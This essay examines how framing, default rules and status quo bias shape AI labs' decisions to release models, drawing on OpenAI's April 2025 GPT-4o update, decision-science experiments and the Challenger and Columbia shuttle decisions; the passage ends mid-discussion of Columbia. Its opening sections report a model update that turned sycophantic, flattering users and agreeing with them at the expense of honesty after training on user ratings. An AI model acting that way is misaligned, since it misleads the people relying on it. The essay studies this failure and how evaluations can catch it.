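# How the framing of release decisions biases the deployment of frontier AI models

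## What does a lab decide when it releases a model?

In a release decision, an AI developer decides whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what restrictions. Developers of the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do this many times a year, for new models and for updates to models already in use. Someone first has to word the question, list the options and decide what happens if nobody objects. These choices make up the framing of the decision. Psychologists and economists have found in experiments that framing can change what people choose even when the options stay the same. It is harder to establish whether this happens inside AI labs, because they publish little about how they deliberate.

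The candidate model is the new model or update under review. The current model is the one users already have. The no-change option is to keep the current model in service instead of releasing the candidate. A lab always has this option, even when nobody writes it down.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's short statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains in some detail how the company reviewed the update and why it went ahead.

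### How OpenAI reviewed the update

The April update was routine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers take an existing model and train it on examples of ideal responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and combine the promising ones into one candidate. In April the adjustments included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

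OpenAI put a finished candidate through several kinds of check. One was offline evaluation, in which staff score the model's responses to a prepared set of prompts, without live users. OpenAI's prompt sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model, though they could only reveal faults that somebody had thought to test for.

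Internal experts also spent a good deal of time using each candidate, in spot checks that OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". These experts are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They judge whether the candidate feels helpful and respectful in use, which OpenAI acknowledges is partly a matter of taste. The checks are meant to catch problems that automated tests miss.

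Safety evaluations measured the candidate model against a safety bar. OpenAI describes them as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could stop a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how its models answered in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to hold up a launch. For models that might be more capable than any before them, it also checked for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For big launches, it published a system card describing the model's safety testing, risks and safeguards.

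Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. OpenAI gave the candidate model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as "blocking." A designer who disliked a candidate model could say so, and the people in charge would consider the objection, but OpenAI's description didn't give it the force of a failed safety test. The company also had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

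### Good numbers and uneasy testers

The April candidate did well on the offline evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*, report that engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

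According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The newspaper's sources said that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the launch. If they are right, people inside the lab had already identified the sycophancy, and "slightly off" understates what they knew. Neither account makes clear how far the complaint got towards whoever made the decision.

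OpenAI launched the model, citing positive signals from users who had tried it, and concluded a week later that this had been "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison drew the same lesson on the day OpenAI's account came out. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That judgement is easy in hindsight. Experts who try a new version of a familiar product will often find something odd about it, and OpenAI has not published how many earlier updates drew similar remarks and then caused no trouble. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how seriously OpenAI should have taken a remark like "slightly off".

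The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's messages). On Monday 28 April they began reverting fully to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

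OpenAI went back to GG, its release from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So if OpenAI had made no change in April, it would still have had a model with a milder form of the same fault.

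In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking one, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
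- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who volunteer try a model before launch and report back.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add tests for sycophancy, and better check whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI kept at least its promise about sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports scores on an offline sycophancy evaluation of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October, OpenAI introduced more evaluation sets alongside an update meant to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. These are the company's own measurements of faults it had by then learned to look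 for. They do not measure how it now weighs a tester's unease about something it has no test for.

### "Should we withhold deploying this update?"

OpenAI also wrote that it had to decide whether to "withhold deploying this update", despite positive evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

The verb "withhold" matters most here, because people withhold things that are otherwise on their way, such as a payment that has fallen due. It makes launching the default and holding back the act that needs a reason. "Despite" then implies that an objector must overcome the good results, while "only" and "subjective" make the objection seem weak before anyone has said what it is.

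OpenAI could instead have asked, "Should we replace the current model, given that testers feel something is off?" The possible actions are the same, and a "no" to this question has the same effect as a "yes" to the one OpenAI asked. But the wording changes the burden of proof, that is, which side must produce evidence and which side wins if neither can. Under OpenAI's wording, the testers need grounds strong enough to outweigh the metrics, and a feeling they cannot yet explain will rarely be enough. Under the alternative, the people who want the update must justify replacing the model. The metrics give them some grounds, but the testers' unease is now an open problem, and the natural next step is to find out what is wrong. When the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI's wording leads to a launch, while the alternative leaves the March version in place.

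The alternative mentions the testers and leaves out the good results, so it favours keeping the current model about as plainly as OpenAI's sentence favours launching. A more even version would name both models and include all the evidence. It would ask whether users should have the March version or HH next week, given that HH did better in the tests and that some experts find its behaviour off. The lab would then need a reason for either answer.

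Psychologists would call each of these wordings a frame. *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) defines a "decision frame" as a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. In a release decision, the frame is the wording, the list of options and the point of comparison used to present the choice. Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational preference should not reverse when only the frame changes, just as the relative height of two mountains should not change with the viewer's position. Their best-known example concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. Of the students who read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 76% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. In a second group, who read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 13% chose it.

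The comparison with OpenAI's question is imperfect. The two descriptions of the disease programme carry the same information, since 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. "Withhold" and "replace" refer to the same two actions, but the sentences around them also differ in which evidence they mention and how they describe it. If the answers differed, some of the difference would come from those sentences and could be rational.

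There is also no good evidence that the wording caused the launch. The sentence comes from a public explanation that OpenAI published a week after the rollout, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone used those words when making the decision. Tversky and Kahneman could compare two groups who read different versions, but OpenAI made its decision only once. The team had numbers it trusted and a commercial interest in users coming back, so it might well have said yes to "should we replace the current model?" too. Still, even when OpenAI was trying to be candid about a mistake, it described withholding the new model as the choice that had needed a justification.

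### Two things that can pass for the status quo

Status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the existing state of affairs, is an ambiguous label for this because the existing state of affairs in April 2025 could mean either of two things. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which named the bias, defines the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Someone thinking about users would take that to be the March version of GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people already had, while someone who had spent weeks preparing the update might take it to be the plan to launch.

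A bias towards the status quo would make the first of these two people too slow to give up the March version and the second too slow to give up the launch. So even if people generally cling to the status quo, we can't infer whether labs release too readily or too reluctantly without knowing which of the two the people deciding treated as the status quo. OpenAI's choice of the word "withhold" suggests that it was the planned launch, but this is weak evidence.

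The model in service can also change very quickly. By the evening of Friday 25 April, HH was the current model, so doing nothing over the weekend would have meant keeping it. After a weekend of loud complaints, OpenAI began to remove it on the Monday, despite any advantage it had gained from being in service.

The default is easier to define than the status quo. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Tee Up Choices*, a summary of work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains that default rules determine what happens if people choose to do nothing. For a release decision, the default is what happens if nobody takes a further step. It can differ from either version of the status quo. If engineers have scheduled a rollout that will proceed unless someone objects, the default is release, even though every user still has the old model. If the rollout cannot start until a named person signs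 a form, the default is the no-change option, however much work has gone into the launch. Experiments suggest that people often stay with a default, so it matters a good deal which rule a lab has.

For the April update, the rule is not public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists among its open questions what the approval process was, who was accountable for authorising the release and what performance threshold the update had to meet. OpenAI clearly recognised that it had a decision to make, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that outside experiments people may never notice that they have a choice, which makes the status quo even more likely to prevail. A lab that ships frequent small updates risks overlooking the choice each time. OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it proactively, but afterwards concluded that there is no such thing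 as a small launch.

OpenAI's promised reforms do not settle whether a model launches by default. OpenAI describes the same reform both as a requirement to "explicitly approve" a model's behaviour before each launch, which implies that nothing ships until somebody says yes, and as treating bad behaviour as a reason for "blocking" a launch, which implies that the launch goes ahead unless somebody says no. These procedures lead to different decisions when testers are uneasy but cannot prove anything, as happened in April.

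## Do people favour whatever happens if they do nothing?

In experiments, people often favour the outcome that requires no action from them, so it may matter whether a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects or waits until somebody approves it. Part of this tendency is status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, and part is omission bias, which makes harm from acting seem worse than equal harm from not acting. The two biases usually favour the same choice in daily life, because keeping what one has takes no action. They conflict when a rollout is scheduled, because keeping the current model then requires somebody to act.

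### Staying with the existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked how they would invest an inheritance, with four options: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Each student read only one version of the question. In some versions the student inherited a sum of money, and in others a great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four options, and switching would cost next to nothing. The share choosing municipal bonds was 32% when nothing was yet invested, 47% when much of the money was already in the bonds and 21% when it was in another option. The groups were small (only 19 students started out with the bonds), but the same ordering appeared for 17 of the 24 options across the questions with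 four options.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the questions and estimated that an option's share as the status quo is about 0.17 plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. An option that half the students would choose in a neutral two-way contest therefore gets 59% when it is the status quo. One that 90% would choose gains about 2 percentage points, and one that 10% would choose gains about 15. Some of that difference arises because a popular option has little room to grow. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser also concluded that the bias weakens as people's preferences get stronger. If the same holds in labs, framing should matter most when the case for release is close.

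Another of their exercises more closely resembles a company reviewing its own past decision. Students managed a regional airline and leased aircraft one year at a time, and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the clearest version, 62% of those who started with a bad economic forecast leased a large fleet, compared with 79% of those who received the same forecast in their second year, after a good first year. The second group's earlier choice had become the status quo, and they cut back less than newcomers would have. Other versions of the exercise gave weaker results, and one showed the opposite effect.

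The original groups were too small for precise estimates. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the comparisons they planned to repeat had, on average, a 57% chance of detecting an effect of the size Samuelson and Zeckhauser observed. They published their plans before collecting data, and repeated four of the scenarios with 311 and then 316 online participants in the United States. The bias reappeared for a road-safety research budget, an investment portfolio and a choice between college jobs, but they found little or no sign of it for the colour of a new car.

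Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the exception. Changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing and the result is certain, whereas someone deciding whether to leave a job may think of moving house and losing friends, even if the scenario doesn't include them. If that is right, some of what looks like bias is caution about drawbacks that the experimenters left out.

People also tend to stick with what they have in real decisions, and this is just as hard to interpret. Only about 3% of Harvard's employees changed their health plan in a typical year in the 1980s. Among those aged 32 to 41, 12% of recent joiners chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, while 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 still had it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used the newcomers' choices to estimate what the others would choose if they were starting afresh. The comparison is imperfect, because long-standing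 members may have stayed to keep their doctor.

When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its own plan, though, 466 members switched to it within a year. People who would not consider an unfamiliar plan were willing to take a variation on their own. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, a later experimental paper, also suggests that the bias may depend on how different the options are. A lab might then scrutinise a routine update less than a wholly new model, just because the update feels like the model already in service.

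### Harm from acting and harm from standing by

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes the best-known experiment on omission bias, which Baron and Ritov ran in 1990. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants were asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people's limit was well below 9 in 10,000. Among those who showed this reluctance to vaccinate, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

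In 1994 the two psychologists put a similar question to 41 people. When the vaccine was half as deadly as the flu, 34% said they probably would not vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 9 in 10,000 and the flu killed 10, 51% said so. People were more willing to vaccinate when children died because the vaccine had failed to protect them than when the same number died from its side effects. So their choices depended on how the children died as well as how many died.

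The bias may extend to real choices. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues posted surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed the bias tended to be more resistant to vaccinating their children. According to MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015), parents who objected to the combined DPT vaccine, which covers whooping cough, would accept an average of only 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from the imaginary flu vaccine. A correlation like this can't show which came first, because parents who already distrusted vaccines may have answered the imaginary case with that distrust in mind.

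*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis that combined results from 21 samples, found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), though there were some signs that weaker results had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. People may therefore condemn a harmful action more than a harmful omission and still choose fairly sensibly between the two.

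When a lab has to act to release a model, omission bias favours holding it back. Reviewers may worry more about the harm a new model does than about the harm users suffer because a better model came late. The bias favours release only if the launch will happen unless somebody stops it.

Researchers have tried to find out whether people care more about keeping the existing state or about not acting. In 1992 Ritov and Baron wrote scenarios in which things would change unless somebody stepped in, and people tended to let the change happen. When both options required action, people showed no preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron concluded that status quo bias was largely omission bias, a preference for inaction.

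Maurice Schweitzer's experiments, published in 1994, supported only part of that conclusion. According to Baron and Ritov, Schweitzer found omission bias when neither option was the status quo, but also status quo bias when neither option was an omission. Baron and Ritov's own 1994 data are consistent with both effects. On a scale from –100 to 100, people rated a pension choice about 8 points higher if it kept the interest rate the same, whether or not it meant changing funds.

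When a rollout is already scheduled, reluctance to intervene would make reviewers more likely to let it go ahead, while any attachment to the current model would make them more likely to stop it. Ritov and Baron's 1992 result suggests that the reluctance to intervene would usually be stronger, but their participants were judging short, imaginary scenarios.

### How large are default effects?

Experiments on defaults usually compare an opt-in form, where people tick a box to take part, with an opt-out form, where they tick a box to stay out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Opt-out forms raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 of the 58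 data sets and clearly negative in two, while the other ten showed no clear effect.

Pension saving is a well-known example. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of the psychology of buying insurance, cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of a US employer that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Staff were free to choose whether to save under either system, but a year after joining, 86% of those enrolled automatically were saving, compared with 49% of those who had to sign up.

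These averages come from published studies, and journals prefer striking results. Researchers dispute how much this matters for nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or incentives. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results on nudging and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

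Maier and colleagues cut the estimated average effect of nudges that change the structure of a decision, a group that includes defaults, from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range was 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. They also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges could work well even if the average effect were zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) bases a counterargument on that variation. Because 91% of the original results were positive, the corrections can reach an average near zero only by assuming that there are many unseen studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, or most nudges may have small effects and a few have large ones. The data cannot settle which. After correcting for selection, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results alone. This suggests that many of the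 successes were real, but the average is a poor forecast of a new nudge's effect because it leaves out the failures.

Government trials avoid part of the problem because researchers can count the failures too. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two large "nudge units" in the United States. The nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the government trials changed the wording or design of letters and emails, so they are better evidence about nudges in general than about defaults.

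Defaults probably have a real effect, sometimes a very large one, but 27 points is a risky guess for a setting as new as release decisions. Many employees never think about their pension form, whereas a release committee meets to think about the launch. The inertia seen with pensions seems more likely with routine updates that nobody calls a meeting about.

### Why people stay put

Loss aversion is the usual explanation for status quo bias. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they measure both from what they see as their current position. Suppose a candidate model is better at coding than the current model but worse at conversation. Someone who starts from the current model will feel the loss in conversation more than the gain in coding, while someone who already thinks of the candidate as the lab's model will see keeping the current one as a loss in coding, and will feel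 that more than the gain in conversation.

Loss aversion can explain the results of the vaccine experiment if parents count deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the flu separately. In 1990, Ritov and Baron told some people that any children killed by the vaccine would have died of the flu anyway, and much of the reluctance to vaccinate disappeared. Loss aversion doesn't easily explain why some people would accept no vaccine risk at all, because they seem to have given no weight to the lives saved.

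Anticipated regret could also contribute. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had made the same profit and had both missed a larger one. About two-thirds thought the investor who had not switched investments would feel better than the one who had. When both investors had got the better of the two outcomes, 58% thought the one who had switched would feel better, although that majority was too small to rule out chance. If release teams are similar, they will expect to feel worse about a harmful launch than about a harmful delay, and perhaps prouder of a successful launch than of a correct decision not to launch.

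People may also keep a default to save effort or because they take it as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how likely the default in each study was to work in these ways. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the existing state of affairs. Saving effort made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because few of the studies made opting out hard.

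Inside a lab, the advice implied by a default could be strong. When senior managers have already scheduled a launch, reviewers can infer what those managers want. They may also learn something about the model, if the managers have seen good evidence for launching it.

Some attachment to the status quo is reasonable. Switching can be expensive, and an option that has been in use for a while is known to work tolerably well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser often told their students that switching was free and still found a bias, so expense can't explain all of it. Real people have used the current model for months, so its worst behaviour is at least partly known, while a planned launch has only the candidate's test results behind it. Experience is therefore a better reason for favouring the current model than for favouring the planned launch.

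### When doing nothing looks strange

Goalkeepers facing a penalty have strong reasons to choose well, and they almost never do nothing. In the 286 professional football penalties that Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied, goalkeepers dived left or right 94% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went to the centre of the goal. Those who stayed in the centre saved about a third of the shots they faced, compared with roughly 13% to 14% for those who dived. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only about 18 kicks, so the one-third figure is uncertain, and kickers would surely adapt if goalkeepers stopped diving. Still, Bar-Eli and colleagues plausibly suggest that letting in a goal feels worse after standing still than after diving, because everyone expects a goalkeeper to dive.

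An earlier bad result can change whether people expect more regret from acting or from doing nothing. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) had people read about two football coaches whose teams lost a match. One coach had changed the team beforehand and the other had not. When readers knew nothing about earlier matches, or knew that the team had won its previous match, they expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. When they knew that the team had lost its previous match, they expected more regret from the coach who made no changes.

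*Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) uses the idea of normality to connect findings on action and inaction. People feel worse about a bad result if something unusual led to it. In most experiments, acting is the unusual choice, so people feel worse when a bad result follows from action. For a goalkeeper, or for a coach after a defeat, inaction is the unusual choice, and people feel worse if they did nothing.

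AI labs could regard either releasing a model or holding it back as normal. A product team that ships an update every couple of months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, will probably see a launch as ordinary and a cancelled launch as something to explain. If users are complaining about the current model, or a rival has overtaken it, leaving it alone may look like the coach's failure to change a losing team. A safety team that has just dealt with a harmful release may instead see a launch as the decision that needs explaining. These are guesses extrapolated from football, and nobody has published an experiment on what release teams regard as normal.

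### A simple model of the default's pull

A short formula shows how a modest pull could change a decision. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the candidate model causes serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *B* the benefit of release, all compared with keeping the current model. An unbiased lab releases the model if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, or *p* × *H* < *B*. Now add a bonus, *k*, for whichever outcome is the default:

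*p* × *H* < *B* + *k*

The bonus is positive if release is the default and negative if holding back is. Dividing by *H* gives the risk at which the lab changes its mind, (*B* + *k*) / *H*. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 200, a bonus of 5 in either direction has these effects:

| Default | *k* | The lab releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Release | +5 | 7.5% |
| Holding back | –5 | 2.5% |

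If the risk is 6%, the expected harm is 12, which exceeds the benefit of 10, yet the lab will release the model if release is the default. At a risk of 4%, the expected harm is only 8, but the lab will withhold the model if withholding is the default. At 1% or 10%, the default doesn't change the decision, which agrees with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that strong preferences weaken the bias. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from any one decision never exceeds the size of the bonus.

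Nobody has measured *k* in an AI lab, and this example uses 5 only to keep the arithmetic simple. The vaccine study offers a rough comparison. The vaccine removed a risk of 10 deaths in 10,000, and the reluctant participants would accept, on average, a risk of about 5 in 10,000 from the vaccine itself. They behaved as if *k* were minus half the benefit, the same proportion as in the last row of the table. For the parents who objected to the DPT vaccine, *k* was about minus three-quarters of the benefit. But these were individuals imagining the death of a child, and the averages leave out people who showed no reluctance.

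*k* should include only the effect of the default itself. If a launch would disrupt customers' software, that disruption reduces *B*. If months of use have shown the current model to be reliable, that should affect the estimate of the candidate's extra risk. A lab could also be cautious without being biased by the default. Reviewers who count every unit of harm twice will stop at a risk of 2.5%, like those in the last row, but they will do so whichever outcome is the default.

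### From individuals to review groups

Most of these experiments tested individuals, often students, who had nothing at stake, but experience and real money do not seem to remove the bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a survey of members of the main US pension fund for academics, who had belonged for 12 years on average. Only 28% had ever changed how they split their contributions between bonds and shares, although changing was free. Goalkeepers, who are experts and get quick feedback, may still be biased. Knowing about the problem may not help much either. After the 1988 experiments, most students readily accepted that people in general had favoured the status quo but slightly doubted that they had done so themselves.

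Expert reviewers have some protection against this bias because they have more information than students answering a questionnaire, and the default should matter less when the evidence is strong. But easy cases need little discussion, so a committee will spend much of its time on close ones, where the default can influence the decision more.

Groups can weaken or strengthen a bias. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed the research in 1996 and found no general rule, because the effect depended on the kind of bias, its strength and how the group reached its decision. To see how the decision rule matters, suppose each of five reviewers has a 59% chance of favouring release because it is the default, and each decides independently. A majority will favour release 67% of the time, so majority voting amplifies the bias. If release requires all five to agree, it will happen only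 7% of the time.

Real reviewers are not independent. They read the same documents and hear one another's opinions, and some report to others in the room. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected organisations to strengthen the preference for the status quo, but they did not test this. A lab could test it by giving several review panels the same evidence on a series of past candidate models. It would tell half the panels, chosen at random, that each model ships unless they stop it, and the other half that it ships only if they approve it. The difference in the risk the two groups accept would give an estimate of *k*.

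## When does a launch date make release the default?

A launch date makes release the default when the launch will go ahead on that date unless somebody stops it. Few organisations choose this rule deliberately. It tends to develop after a manager picks the date and before the launch, without any change to the written procedure. AI labs publish little about their schedules, so the best evidence comes from spaceflight, where public inquiries questioned the people involved in launch decisions.

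### How a date becomes a default

A senior manager chooses a launch date, perhaps to get ahead of a rival, and can easily change it at first. Then other people start to rely on it. Engineers reserve computing capacity, the marketing team briefs journalists, and partners build products on the new model. Each commitment makes a delay more disruptive and adds to the number of people who would have to be told about it.

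Testing usually comes last, so if the launch date is fixed, any delay in earlier work leaves less time for it. Suppose a lab plans five weeks of training and three weeks of testing. If training runs two weeks (40%) over, testing is cut by two-thirds, to one week.

Finding no faults is then much less reassuring. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the candidate model has a serious fault, and that testers find such faults at a steady rate, after two weeks on average. If they have found nothing after *t* weeks, the chance that the fault is there anyway is:

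0.15 × e^(–*t*/2) / (0.15 × e^(–*t*/2) + 0.85)

If testers find no serious fault, the remaining risk is about 4% after three weeks of testing and 10% after one. A lab that accepts risks of up to 5% should therefore launch in the first case and keep testing in the second, even though the testers would report the same result in both.

By the last week, stopping the launch means a particular person must disappoint everyone who relied on the date. A tester who feels uneasy has had little time to find out why and so has little evidence to show that person, which makes the launch more likely to go ahead.

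Dates are also useful because, without one, a cautious reviewer can always ask for another test while users wait for a better model. But a lab can set a date for the decision without choosing the outcome in advance.

### Challenger: proving that a launch is unsafe

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, recommended against launching, and their managers then reversed the recommendation.

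Under NASA's formal rules, the default was not to launch. Contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at several levels then held reviews. Thiokol signed its certificate on 9 January, and NASA held the main readiness review on 15 January. The paperwork did not mention the O-rings, although hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights.

By 27 January the procedure had changed, and Challenger would fly unless someone reported a problem. NASA postponed that day's launch because of crosswinds and aimed for the next morning. At 2 p.m., with a very cold night forecast, managers decided to continue the countdown and asked team members to call if any problems arose.

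In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal, and the flight at 53°F had left a lot of soot between the rings. Their evidence was patchy, though, because soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when participants asked him to.

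George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint. He thought Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule could delay launches until April.

Mulloy treated the existing launch rules as the status quo and the 53°F limit as the change that needed justification. But the engineers could have said just as accurately that NASA was proposing the change, since it wanted to fly in much colder weather than ever before.

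Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that his colleagues had found the evidence on temperature "inconclusive, and therefore they recommended a launch".

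Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly noticed during the meeting that the roles had switched, though Lund did not realise it until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

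The launch date was not the only pressure on Thiokol. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer", which they might have done even without a schedule to meet. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights. Hardy had also said during the call that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company's objection was effectively a veto, which it withdrew within a couple of hours.

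NASA was able to delay the launch, since it had done so that same day because of wind. It had agreed on wind limits in advance, so nobody had to win an argument about them that night, but it had no such limit for how cold a joint could be.

When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The launch director and the two most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected. The launch director later testified that they would not have launched if they had known.

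### Columbia: flying before the answer was due

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on a flight the previous October, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA decided to keep flying.

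NASA had classified every earlier known loss of foam from this part of the tank as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that staff had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 managers rejected that label for the latest loss. They gave the tank's project team an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so two shuttles would fly before the team had to explain the loss.

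The new label allowed shuttles to keep flying during the investigation, whereas the old one would have required launches to wait for its findings. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses, although the project team had not yet reported on the cause.

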